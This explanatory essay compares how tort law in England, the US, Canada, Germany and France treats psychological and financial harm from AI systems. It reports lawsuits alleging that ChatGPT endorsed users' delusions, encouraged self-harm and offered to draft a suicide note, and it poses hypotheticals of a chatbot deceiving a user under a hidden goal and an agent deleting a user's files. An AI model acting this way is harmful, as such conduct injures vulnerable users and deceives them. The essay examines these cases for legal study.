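# What counts as damage in law, and whether it covers psychological and informational harm caused by AI

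## What the law means by damage

When one person's conduct injures another or causes them to lose money, a court can order the first to pay compensation. Lawyers call this field civil liability. In nearly all of it, the person who sues, called the claimant, has to show damage, meaning a setback that the law recognises as a ground for compensation. Broken legs and burnt houses qualify almost everywhere. AI systems make the condition harder to apply because much of what they do affects people through words and files. A chatbot can reinforce someone's delusion, or give false information that costs a user their savings. A software agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can delete a folder of photographs. Whether these people have suffered damage depends on the country, the kind of claim, and sometimes details that seem minor to an outsider.

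Harm, damage and damages mean different things. Harm is any setback to a person or group, whether or not a court would act on it. Damage is harm that the law recognises, and damages are the money a court awards for it. If a careless driver knocks down a cyclist, who is left with a broken wrist and a lasting dislike of traffic, both are harm. The broken wrist is certainly damage, but the dislike of traffic probably isn't. The money the driver's insurer pays the cyclist is damages.

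Researchers who study AI mostly use the widest of these words. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) treats a companion chatbot as harmful if people end up worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Its list of harms includes death, suffering, deception, reduced autonomy and a decline in the quality of someone's friendships. Courts make a similar comparison. Under the French Ministry of Justice's *Reform Bill on Civil Liability* (2017), a proposal and not law, compensation should put victims as nearly as possible where they would have been without the harmful act, with neither a loss nor an advantage. But courts do not compensate every way of being worse off, and the law of damage is largely a set of decisions about which ways count.

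### A requirement of its own

A claim for compensation has several elements, and it fails if any one is missing. Fault means that the defendant, the party being sued, acted carelessly or on purpose. Some rules replace fault with defect, which means roughly that a product was less safe than people could legitimately expect. Damage is the result of the fault or defect, and causation is the link between them. Proving causation when an AI system is involved is a separate subject.

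A driver who runs a red light on an empty road is at fault but owes nobody compensation, because nobody was harmed. Similarly, if a company released a chatbot without safety testing, a user who was not harmed would have no claim in negligence, the part of English law that deals with carelessness. Someone struck by lightning in a field has been harmed but has no one to sue, because nobody was at fault.

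German lawyers distinguish an injury from the damage that results from it. A University of Trier checklist for students starts with the injury, such as a broken wrist, then moves through the act, the causal link, unlawfulness and fault. Only then does it reach the damage that money or repair can make good, such as the hospital bill.

Some claims do not require proof of loss, such as trespass in English law and a creditor's claim to interest on a late payment in French law. But negligence and product liability, the most likely claims for someone harmed by an AI system, both require damage.

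### The lungs in Rothwell

On this point, English lawyers cite *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating* (2007). Employers had negligently exposed their workers to asbestos dust, and the workers had developed pleural plaques, patches of fibrous thickening on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse, but they show that the body contains asbestos fibres, which can independently cause fatal disease. The workers were understandably anxious, and one developed clinical depression after the diagnosis. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously rejected all their claims.

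*Dryden and others v Johnson Matthey Plc* (Black, 2018), a later UK Supreme Court judgment, reviewed the reasoning. Lord Hoffmann had described damage as "an abstract concept of being worse off, physically or economically". A change in the body is not enough, since a successful operation also changes the body. Lord Hope was willing to call the plaques an injury but found no damage because the injury did no harm. His reason was partly practical, since if people could sue over every slight bruise, the legal costs would far exceed what was at stake.

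Neither the risk of future illness nor the workers' anxiety about it was damage. Nor could the workers combine plaques, risk and anxiety to establish damage, as Stevens (2007) pointed out in *Johnston v NEI* (the title is another name for the same litigation). This matters for AI cases, where a claimant may have a little distress and some worry about what a system has done with their information, but no single substantial setback.

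The depressed claimant, unlike the others, had suffered damage, because psychiatric illness can count as damage. He lost because his employer could not reasonably have foreseen that a person of ordinary fortitude would become ill in his circumstances.

Medicine does not settle whether pleural plaques count as damage. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords*, the ruling overturned twenty years of settled practice. In 2009 the Scottish Parliament passed an Act to reverse it for Scotland. Insurers, who would have to pay, challenged the Act and lost in the UK Supreme Court's *AXA General Insurance Limited and others v The Lord Advocate and others* (2011). The judges held that this was a question of social policy on which they should respect the elected parliament's view unless it was manifestly without reasonable foundation. The same scarred membrane is therefore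 damage in Scotland but not in England. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, deciding which losses a claimant can recover is always a normative judgment, and the everyday meaning of words like "damage" is little help.

### Where the line fell next

A claimant can have damage without symptoms, despite what *Rothwell* might suggest, and *Dryden* shows why. The claimants worked in factories that made catalytic converters. Their employer, in breach of its safety duties, failed to clean the factories properly, and exposure to platinum salts changed the workers' immune systems. They had no symptoms, but with further exposure most people in their condition would develop an allergy, with running eyes, skin irritation and breathing trouble, so the company took them off the work. Two lost their jobs, and the third moved to a role that, he said, paid much less.

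The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both found that the workers had not been injured and had lost only wages. They therefore treated the claim as one for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. English law imposes no general duty to take care to avoid causing such loss.

The Supreme Court disagreed. The company had conceded that a worker who became sensitive to sunlight would have a claim, but it argued that platinum salts were different because nobody meets them in everyday life. Black rejected this because working around the salts had been part of these workers' everyday life. She compared the workers to coffee tasters whose sense of taste is dulled so slightly that it would not matter in another trade. The sensitisation was damage because it had taken away part of the workers' bodily capacity for work, whereas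 the plaques in *Rothwell* were only a marker of past exposure.

Once the sensitisation counted as damage, the lost wages became consequential loss, meaning loss that follows from recognised damage, rather than pure economic loss. The company also asked about a worker about to retire, for whom sensitisation would make no difference. Black answered that this worker would have suffered damage too, but would receive less in damages.

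These judgments address three questions that will also resolve most disputes about AI. The first is whether the law protects the interest against injury, as it does the body, health, property and reputation. The second is whether the setback is serious enough, and the third is which consequential losses the claimant may add. The *Rothwell* workers had a protected interest, their health, but lost because the setback was not serious enough. In *Dryden*, whether the claimants could recover their financial losses depended entirely on the first two questions. A large financial loss is often recoverable only if it results from an injury, even a small one.

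### Open clauses, lists and closed lists

Legal systems differ most over which interests they protect, and they write the rule in three ways.

Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, in the Ministry of Justice's English version, obliges anyone whose fault causes harm to another to make reparation for it. The clause is open, in that it lists no protected interests and does not distinguish a broken arm from a lost investment or a bereavement. "Harm" here translates the French legal term *dommage*. The translator of the 2017 bill explains in a note that he avoided "damage" because English readers tend to think of something physical, whereas *dommage* includes grief and upset. French lawyers also distinguish *dommage* from *préjudice*, the loss that a person suffers as a result of it.

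An open clause still limits what counts as damage. The bill would have required a loss to be certain and to consist of an injury to a lawful interest, whether or not that interest was financial. It would have compensated a lost chance only if the chance was really gone, and always for less than the full benefit the chance could have brought.

Section 823 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* makes a person liable for unlawfully injuring, on purpose or by negligence, another's life, body, health, freedom, property "or another right". Lawyers read the last phrase as covering only rights comparable to property. Wealth as such is not on the list, so someone who has only lost money has to rely on another provision. The code has provisions for breach of a statute that exists to protect people in the claimant's position, false statements of fact that endanger a person's credit or livelihood, and intentional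 damage contrary to public policy. If the injury is to the person, the claimant can also recover for its effects on their livelihood, and section 843 provides for regular payments where earning capacity has been lost.

A closed statutory list is stricter still, because it doesn't end with a phrase like "another right". The French rules on defective products are an example, even though they are in the same code as article 1240. They cover harm from personal injury and, above a set amount, harm from damage to property other than the defective product. The EU's 2024 product liability directive also uses a closed list, with different contents.

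A person may lose money by trusting a false statement, without falling ill or suffering any property damage. Under article 1240 the loss can count as damage, and the claimant must then establish fault and causation. The main German provision does not cover the loss because no listed interest has been harmed, so the claimant has to find a narrower rule that applies. The claim fails under the French product rules. A closed list makes liability more predictable, especially for producers and their insurers, but it excludes people whose kind of loss the drafters did not foresee or chose to leave out. An open clause lets a judge decide, after the loss has happened, whether it counts.

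### Who can claim, and under what

Three bodies of law matter for harm done by AI systems. The first is tort law, the general law of civil wrongs outside contract. Anyone who has suffered damage can bring a claim against whoever wrongfully caused it, and normally has to prove fault. Article 1240, section 823 and English negligence are all part of tort law.

A product liability regime lets a person injured by a defective product sue the producer without having bought anything from it and without proving that it was careless. In French law, the claimant must still prove the harm, the defect and the causal link between them. These rules leave other claims intact, so the same person can use them for the kinds of harm they cover and sue under ordinary fault rules for the rest.

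A liability treaty sets common rules among states on compensation for damage from one kind of activity, such as nuclear power, carriage by air or the shipping of oil. The treaty usually fixes who has to pay and for what, and victims then claim in national courts. Under a few treaties, governments claim from each other instead. For example, under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, a state presents the claim, even for losses its citizens have suffered.

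### Four invented incidents

The differences are easier to see with the facts held still. The four incidents that follow are fictional, and so are the sums.

In the hospital case, a chatbot endorses a user's delusion for six weeks, and doctors then diagnose a psychotic episode. The user pays 8,000 euros for care and loses 12,000 euros in earnings. If the illness counts as damage, the 20,000 euros are consequential loss. If it doesn't, they are pure economic loss, which is how the lower courts treated the platinum workers' lost wages before the Supreme Court reversed their decision.

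In the savings case, a user loses 18,000 euros by acting on a chatbot's false claims. The sum is close to the one in the hospital case, but this loss does not result from illness or injury, so it is pure economic loss.

In the deleted files case, a freelancer lets an AI agent operate a computer, and the agent deletes the family photos and a client database. Recovering the photos costs 600 euros. Recovering the database costs 2,400 euros, and the freelancer loses a further 5,000 euros in work, for a total of 8,000 euros. The computer itself is undamaged, so the outcome depends largely on whether a legal system treats files as property, and on whether it treats private and business files alike.

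In the changed opinion case, a chatbot with a hidden goal misleads a user, who changes a political view as a result. The user suffers no illness, expense or other effect, and may never find out. This is deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief. Knox and colleagues would count it as a harm whatever its consequences. A lawyer would first ask which interest the chatbot had injured, and most lists of protected interests have no obvious candidate.

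## Psychological injury in tort law

The user in the hospital case has a psychotic episode after a chatbot endorses their delusion for six weeks. Nobody touched the user or damaged their property. Courts in England, the United States, Canada and Germany all accept that a mind can be injured, but most attach conditions to such claims that they would not attach to a claim for a broken wrist. A lawyer usually starts with whether the claimant has an illness or only distress, then looks at how the harm reached them, and considers the defendant's state of mind last.

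### Illness or distress

In English law, a claimant for psychological injury has to show what Lord Bridge, in *McLoughlin v O'Brian* (1982), called "a positive psychiatric illness". Lawyers now call this a recognised psychiatric illness, meaning a condition that medicine diagnoses. They normally prove it with a psychiatrist's report that refers to the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases or the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and psychotic episodes qualify. Distress and other normal emotions don't, and even deep grief doesn't unless it develops into a condition a psychiatrist would diagnose.

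German courts apply a similar threshold, treating a mental disturbance as an injury to health under section 823 if it amounts to an illness. The EU's 2024 product liability directive also requires a medically recognised condition. The Montreal Convention, which governs international air travel, covers only "bodily injury".

The requirement of a recognised diagnosis is easier to meet for psychosis than for dependency. Someone might talk to a companion app for nine hours a day, stop seeing friends and be unable to cut down. The World Health Organization's classification has an entry for gaming disorder, but neither it nor the DSM has one for dependency on a chatbot. A psychiatrist might also diagnose depression, or use a residual category, and the claim would then meet the requirement. Otherwise the person has been harmed but, in English law, has probably not suffered damage.

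In *Saadati v Moorhead* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada held that claimants can recover for mental injury without a diagnosed psychiatric illness. Mr Saadati had been in five road collisions, and BLG's *Proving Mental Injury* (2017) reports that the trial judge found the second had caused him psychological injury. Friends and relatives had testified that his personality had changed. An appeal court threw out his award because no expert had identified a recognised illness, but the Supreme Court restored it. Claimants do not need a diagnostic label to sue over a physical injury, and the judges found no cogent reason to treat mental injury differently, according to Law Times' *No necessary relationship between reasonably foreseeable mental injury and diagnostic classification*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Supreme Court of Canada confirms psychiatric diagnosis not required for recovery* explains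 that the claim depends on the symptoms and their effect on the claimant.

A Canadian claimant still needs a disturbance that is "serious and prolonged". McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court concludes there is no need to prove psychiatric illness* contrasts this with the emotional disturbances that everyone has occasionally. The Canadian test may be stricter than the English one in one respect, because the English test has no minimum duration. Psychiatrists have a diagnosis for psychotic episodes that last between a day and a month. Someone who recovered fully from such an episode after three weeks would have a recognised illness in England, but in Canada might have to argue that three weeks is prolonged.

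In the United States, the rules on psychological injury vary by state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which aren't binding but which judges often follow. Section 45 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines emotional harm as impairment or injury to a person's emotional tranquillity. That definition would cover even minor upset, so sections 46 to 48 limit when a claimant can recover. The emotional harm must be severe or serious, and it must have been caused in one of a few ways. A diagnosis helps prove seriousness but isn't required.

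### Users and onlookers

In English law, a primary victim is someone directly affected by the defendant's conduct, and a secondary victim is someone who becomes ill because of what happens to another person. A chatbot's user is almost always a primary victim. The user's parents, partner and children are secondary victims, and most of their claims would fail.

Lloyd and Bagot (2024), in *The Supreme Court looks de Novo at Secondary Victim claims*, write that in England nobody generally has a legally compensable interest in another person's physical well-being. They give two exceptions. The Fatal Accidents Act 1976 lets certain relatives claim after a wrongful death, and secondary victims can sometimes claim for their own psychiatric illness.

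The rules for secondary victims come mainly from *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1991), which followed a fatal crush at the Hillsborough football stadium. Relatives of the victims sued the police for psychiatric illness. Some had watched on television or identified a body afterwards. Every claimant whose case reached the House of Lords lost. The House of Lords required a secondary victim to have a close tie of love and affection with the person hurt, to be near the event in time and place, and to perceive it with their own senses. The illness also had to come from a sudden shock at something horrifying.

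In *Paul and another (Appellants) v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (Respondent)* (2024), two girls who had watched their father collapse and die in the street claimed that a hospital had failed to diagnose his heart disease fourteen months earlier. The UK Supreme Court rejected their claim and those of two other families by six judges to one. The majority held that a secondary victim must witness an accident or its immediate aftermath. Devereux Chambers' *Supreme Court hand down Judgment in Secondary Victim Case* gives the majority's definition of an accident as an unexpected or unintended event that injures someone by violent external means, which excludes a death from untreated disease. Mawdesley-Thomas (2024), in *Paul (and others) v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (and others)*, explains that the judges also dropped the need for a sudden shock and a horrifying event, so the rule became looser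 for witnesses of accidents but excluded nearly everyone else. Lord Burrows, dissenting, thought that allowing the claims would have been a principled development of the law.

Relatives of chatbot users would have weak claims under *Paul*. A wife who develops depression while watching her husband lose touch with reality over several months has not witnessed an accident. Suicide is harder to classify. The means are usually violent, but the person who dies generally intends the act, and it is unclear whether the majority's definition of an accident covers it. Leitch argues in *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court* that earlier cases did not require an accident and that the concept is less certain than the majority suggested.

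German law moved the other way in December 2022, when the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on the claim of a father who had become mentally ill after the defendant sexually abused his young daughter. The father had not seen the abuse. German courts had previously required relatives in his position to show a disturbance worse than relatives normally suffer at such news. The court dropped that condition, so a relative's mental disturbance now counts as an injury to health if it amounts to an illness, as it would for a direct victim. The relative must still show that the law should attribute the illness to the wrongdoer. If the direct victim dies, a 2017 amendment also gives close relatives some money for their grief, even if they are not ill.

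American law is closer to English law on this point. Under section 48 of the Restatement, the onlooker must be a close family member of someone who suffers sudden serious bodily injury, and must perceive the event as it happens. California has a similar rule. In *Thing v La Chusa* (1989), a mother who reached the roadside shortly after a car had hit her son could not recover for her distress. Canadian courts have no equivalent list of conditions. They apply the ordinary requirements of negligence to relatives' claims, including whether the harm was foreseeable and how closely the parties were connected.

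A primary victim must still show that the harm was foreseeable, but *Page v Smith* (1995) makes this easier. Mr Page was physically unhurt in a car crash, though a chronic fatigue condition that had been in remission came back. The House of Lords held by three to two that because the careless driver could have foreseen some physical injury, it did not matter that nobody could have foreseen the illness Mr Page actually suffered. The depressed worker in *Rothwell* failed with the same argument because his illness came from learning about an old exposure, not from an immediate danger.

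A chatbot that encourages a user to hurt themselves creates a foreseeable physical danger, so *Page v Smith* might help that user. If the chatbot only flatters a user about their theory of numbers, the user must meet a harder test by showing that psychiatric illness was itself foreseeable, normally in a person of ordinary fortitude. Canada applies the same standard. In *Mustapha v Culligan* (2008), a man became seriously depressed after seeing dead flies in an unopened bottle of drinking water, and the Supreme Court rejected his claim because a person of ordinary fortitude would not have reacted that way.

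Defendants who know that a particular person is vulnerable can't argue that someone of ordinary fortitude would not have been harmed. English courts have developed this rule mostly in claims about stress at work, where much depends on what the employer knew about the employee. A chatbot company may hold months of someone's conversations, including remarks about sleepless nights or a worried brother. Whether a court would treat the company as knowing what those conversations contain is an open and probably important question.

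### Carelessness and intention

Section 46 of the Restatement applies to anyone who intentionally or recklessly causes severe emotional harm through extreme and outrageous conduct, even if the claimant was not in physical danger.

English law has a comparable claim with different limits. It began with *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), in which a practical joker told a woman that her husband had broken his legs, and she became seriously ill from the shock. In *Rhodes v OPO* (2015) the Supreme Court limited the claim to unjustified words or conduct directed at the claimant by someone who intends to cause physical harm or severe distress. Recklessness isn't enough, and the claimant must suffer a physical injury or a recognised psychiatric illness. Ontario's version requires a visible and provable illness, so since *Saadati* a person there may need more proof of illness against a defendant who acted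 on purpose than against one who was careless.

A software company rarely wants its users to fall ill, so American claimants would usually have to show recklessness, using evidence that the company knew of a serious risk and carried on. The chatbot's "intentions" would not establish recklessness, because the defendant is the company.

Most claims will therefore be about negligence. Section 47 of the Restatement allows recovery for serious emotional harm caused by negligence in two situations. In the first, the defendant put the claimant in danger of immediate bodily harm, and that danger caused the emotional harm. In the second, the negligence occurred in a category of activity, undertaking or relationship where it is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. The traditional examples of the second are a telegraph company that wrongly announces a death and an undertaker who mishandles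 a body. Courts decide which categories qualify, and they have added new ones slowly.

There is a reasonable argument that running a companion chatbot belongs in the same category as the work of telegraph companies and undertakers, where carelessness ordinarily causes emotional harm. A company that sells an artificial friend or partner is selling emotional attachment, so careless design is more likely to harm users emotionally than physically. The company also deals with each user individually over a long period, somewhat as a therapist does with a patient.

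The arguments against are also strong. Most people who use these products come to no serious harm, whereas a false report of a child's death would devastate almost anyone. The older categories involve few claimants and one obvious kind of mistake, but it is harder to say what counts as a mistake in a conversation that lasts for months. The Restatement generally measures seriousness by what a reasonable person would suffer, so a company could argue that only unusually vulnerable users become ill.

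Much would depend on what the company was selling. A court could accept a claim over an app marketed as a romantic partner and still reject one over a general assistant that people use for recipes and spreadsheets. The ChatGPT claimants are suing over a general assistant, but they argue that its design made it more like a companion.

In *Potter v Firestone* (1993), a case about people who feared cancer after a company dumped toxic waste near their homes, the California Supreme Court held that there is no general duty to avoid causing emotional distress. A claimant must show that the defendant breached some other duty, or one it had taken on concerning the claimant's emotional condition. A company that advertises emotional support may have taken on such a duty. Claimants can also rely on the duty to make a safe product, which partly explains why product claims dominate the California lawsuits.

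### Floods, proof and trivial upset

Lord Steyn gave the best-known defence of the English limits on claims for psychiatric injury in *White v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire* (1998), a claim by police officers who had been on duty at Hillsborough. He argued that courts find it difficult and expensive to separate acute grief from psychiatric illness, and that the prospect of compensation may unconsciously slow a claimant's recovery. Without limits, he said, far more people could sue, and the total liability could be out of proportion to the defendant's negligence. He admitted that the law had become "a patchwork quilt of distinctions which are difficult to justify", but thought only Parliament could reform it.

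The fear of a flood of claims arose from accidents with many onlookers. It applies differently to a chatbot, where each victim is a direct user and there are a great many users. Lawyers for the ChatGPT claimants cite a figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in 100,000 of them developed a diagnosable illness because of the product, a rate invented for illustration, there would be about 7,000 claimants. A court might take this as a reason for caution, or as a sign that the product was doing a lot of damage. *Saadati* supports the second view, since the Canadian judges thought that the ordinary requirements of negligence, properly applied, were enough protection against unlimited liability.

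Doubts about proof are weaker in claims about chatbots than in most psychiatric claims. Someone who says a car crash changed their personality has to rely on memory and other people's impressions, but a chatbot user often has a dated transcript. It may show when a belief appeared, how the user's messages changed and what the software replied, although it can't show whether the user would have become ill anyway.

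A threshold of seriousness can exclude trivial claims, such as one over a chatbot's rude reply, and requiring a diagnosis is a crude substitute for it. Some diagnosable phobias barely affect a person's life, while a year of misery may not fit any diagnosis. The better argument for requiring a diagnosis is that it gives insurers and judges a fairly predictable test. The rules on onlookers are harder to defend. In 1998 the Law Commission, which advises the UK government on law reform, recommended that onlookers with a close tie to the victim should no longer have to show that they were close to the event in time and space or perceived it directly. Parliament never acted on the recommendation.

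### What the ChatGPT claimants plead

The largest group of chatbot claims is in California. In November 2025 lawyers asked for eight lawsuits against OpenAI to be coordinated under one judge as the ChatGPT psychological harm litigation. By February there were twelve cases, and the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

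The claimants' injuries are still only alleged, and no ruling reported by early December 2026 appears to decide whether they are enough for a claim. When the court coordinated the cases, it paused challenges to the pleadings until a new judge took charge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that this judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the claimants' lawyers in August. The main legal dispute so far is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. That would not necessarily help the company under section 47, whose wording about undertakings and relationships fits a service rather well.

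Courts elsewhere have not filled the gap. The federal order in *Garcia*, a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death, dealt with whether a chatbot app can be a product. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, but the ruling was about overlap with the state proceedings. Claimants have had more success against social media companies. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports state court verdicts for young users in New Mexico and in the California case known as K.G.M.

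The claims involve four kinds of harm, which meet different rules.

| Harm to the user | England | United States | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Damage; the estate and certain relatives can claim | Damage; state statutes decide which relatives can claim | Damage; provincial statutes decide which relatives can claim | Damage; dependants can claim lost support, close relatives a sum for grief |
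| Physical self-harm | Bodily injury, so damage | Bodily harm; the limits in sections 46 to 48 do not apply to it | Bodily injury, so damage | Injury to the body, so damage |
| Diagnosed mental illness | Damage, if the illness or a physical injury was foreseeable | Depends on section 46, section 47 or a separate duty | Damage, if serious and prolonged | Injury to health |
| Distress alone | Not damage in negligence | Recoverable only if serious, and through the same routes as illness | Damage only if serious and prolonged | Not an injury to health |

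Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026) count at least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI companion app, by the end of 2025. Seven of the ten users had died by suicide. The best-known lawsuit is *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), brought by the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at sixteen. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, gave him information about methods of suicide and offered to draft a note. They bring seven claims: design defect and failure to warn, each under strict liability and negligence, plus unfair competition, wrongful death, and a survival action, which carries on the claim Adam could have brought himself.

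Since a death is plainly damage, the arguments in *Raine* will be about defect, fault and cause. The Raines' own distress plays a small part in the case. None of the seven claims is for a bystander's distress, and Adam's mother would probably fail California's test for such a claim because she found him a few hours after his last exchange with the chatbot. Wrongful death damages in California compensate relatives for the loss of a person's love and companionship, but not for grief.

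Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a claim by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If he proves a physical injury, most of the special rules in this section would not apply, and he could also claim for his mental suffering. His existing illness would then raise the questions of what caused the harm and how much he would have suffered anyway.

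**Illness without physical injury.** The case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario, involves no death or physical injury, and he says he had no earlier mental illness. In *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, his lawyers say that he asked ChatGPT to explain pi in May 2025, and that the conversation turned into a supposed mathematical discovery that could break the encryption behind global payments. He alleges that he asked for a reality check more than fifty times and was reassured every time. He spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, forgot to eat, and wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police about the danger. Then he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real near zero.

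The petition for coordination describes his injury as "AI-related delusional disorder". Delusional disorder is a standard diagnosis, but the diagnostic manuals have no AI-related version, and the American manual requires delusions that last at least a month. His lawyers may therefore need an expert to choose a different diagnosis. Canada, where he lives, no longer requires a diagnosis, although a judge there would want to know how long the effects lasted. In California he relies on product liability, negligence and unfair competition. His alleged financial and reputational losses would be much easier to recover as consequences of an illness than on their own.

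Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the first group of cases, says the surviving claimants also experienced involuntary commitment and debt. In October the organisation, now called Tech Justice Law, announced two more such claims, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Both allege AI-induced psychosis after months of conversations, and both are now recovering.

**Dependency and distress.** Paul Hebert sued OpenAI in May 2026 without a lawyer. According to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*, he alleges that using ChatGPT caused or worsened a psychological decline between March and August 2025. In one episode, the chatbot allegedly told him to lock down his home while he had a firearm. Hebert runs a group called the AI Recovery Collective and has written a book on dependency.

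Unlike the earlier lawsuits in the coordinated group, his includes a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, the wrong described in section 46. He alleges that he wrote to OpenAI four times about suicide between June and August 2025 and got no answer. If he proves it, this could be his strongest evidence of recklessness, because it concerns what people at the company knew or ignored, though it would not help with anything he suffered before June. The firearm episode could amount to danger of immediate bodily harm, which would bring him within section 47 without any argument about special categories. In England he would need a psychiatrist to diagnose something more than dependency.

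### The hospital case in four countries

The user's damage is clearest under German law, because a psychotic episode is an injury to health. The user can claim the resulting 20,000 euros in care costs and lost earnings, as well as compensation for suffering. They still have to show that the company carelessly breached a duty to keep its product safe. The company would point out that the user already had a delusion, but German courts generally hold a wrongdoer liable even when the victim was already vulnerable, unless the trigger was trivial.

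The illness also qualifies in England, but foreseeability is harder to prove. If the conversations created no physical danger, the user must show either that psychiatric illness was foreseeable in a person of ordinary fortitude or that the company knew or should have known about this user's condition. Six weeks of messages about a delusion would be good evidence that it knew or should have known. The user must also persuade the court that a chatbot company owes its users a duty to protect their mental health, a question no English court seems to have decided.

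A Canadian court would probably find a six-week decline that ended in a diagnosis serious and prolonged. *Mustapha* would be the company's strongest precedent. The company would argue that a chatbot's agreement, like a fly in a bottle, would not seriously harm an ordinary person. The user would reply that the chatbot agreed with them every day for six weeks.

In the United States, a claim under section 47 of the Restatement would depend on whether running the chatbot belongs to a special category of activity, because the user was in no immediate physical danger. The user would not need to show this if the company was reckless and its conduct outrageous. The user could also argue that psychosis is a disease of the brain and therefore bodily harm, in which case section 47 would not apply. In California, the user could claim that the chatbot was a defective product, as Brooks has.

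Suppose the user had spent the same six weeks deluded and lost the same 12,000 euros in earnings, but recovered without seeing a doctor. Unless an expert could diagnose the episode afterwards, an English or German court would find no injury to health, and the lost earnings would be pure economic loss. In Canada, the user's family could testify about what they had seen, and the earnings would still be recoverable if the judge found the disturbance serious and prolonged.

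## False statements that cost money or reputation

The user in the savings case has suffered only pure economic loss, which English and American negligence law does not usually compensate. Judges apply the rule strictly. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), builders carelessly cut the electricity cable to a factory while metal was melting in the furnace. The English Court of Appeal awarded the owner £368 for the spoiled metal and £400 for the profit on it. It awarded nothing for the £1,767 of profit the owner lost on four more batches that it could not melt during the power cut, because that loss did not follow from damage to its property.

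The usual defence of the rule is that one careless act can cause financial loss to too many people. One cut cable can interrupt hundreds of businesses, and a careless sentence in a set of accounts can mislead everyone who reads it. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), the American judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make careless auditors liable to every lender who relied on their work. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". As with psychiatric injury, this worry applies only partly to a chatbot, because a great many people use the system but each answer normally goes to one person. Judges also point out that ordinary competition causes financial loss all the time, and that people who deal with each other can agree by contract who bears which risk.

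The EU's 2024 product liability directive does not cover pure economic loss. In England and the United States, a claimant without a useful contract can recover such loss only if the facts fit one of a few exceptions.

### Deceit

Deceit, which American lawyers usually call fraud, covers lies that cause loss to the person deceived. In England the claimant must show that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and meant the claimant to act on it. The claimant must also have acted on the statement and suffered a loss as a result, which can be purely financial.

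In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. They honestly believed that the regulator would consent, but the regulator refused. The House of Lords held that an honest belief defeats a claim in deceit, even if the belief is careless or foolish.

It is hard to find anyone who had a belief about a chatbot's statement, because courts do not treat software as having a state of mind and nobody at the company normally sees an answer before the user does. English law won't readily establish dishonesty by combining one person's statement with another person's knowledge. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent innocently praised a bungalow whose owner knew that it had serious defects. The buyers' claim for deceit failed because the agent was honest and the owner had not known what the agent would say.

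Singapore's courts faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over trades that two computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. This approach works when a program does only what its programmer specified, but the developers of a language model do not write its answers.

Recklessness is the more promising argument. A company that releases a chatbot knows that some of its answers will be false. The company can reply that it does care whether the answers are true, because it works hard to reduce errors. That reply would be much weaker if users had reported a particular false answer and the company had not corrected it.

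English courts compensate a claimant who proves deceit for all the loss that flows directly from the lie, even if nobody could have foreseen it, and do not reduce the award because the claimant was gullible. American law is less generous to gullible claimants, because it requires their reliance on the lie to have been justifiable.

### Careless advice

The leading English case on careless statements is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the bank's customers was creditworthy, received a reassuring reply, and lost about £17,000 when the customer failed. The House of Lords said that a person with special skill or knowledge can owe a duty of care over a statement if they take on responsibility for it and the other person reasonably relies on it. The agency lost the case because the bank had given its reply "without responsibility".

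*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) narrowed the duty to cases where the adviser should know who will receive the statement, what kind of transaction it is for, and that the recipient will probably rely on it without checking. An investment assistant on a bank's website could easily meet that test. The company behind a general chatbot has a better defence, because it can say it didn't know the user was about to invest. The user would answer that they had said so in the chat. As with messages that reveal a mental illness, the claim may depend on whether a company counts as knowing what is in its own logs.

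The company will also rely on its warnings, as the bank did in *Hedley Byrne*. But in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. The surveyor knew that such buyers usually trusted the report and did not pay for a second one. A warning under the chat box that the AI may make mistakes would face a similar test today under consumer legislation.

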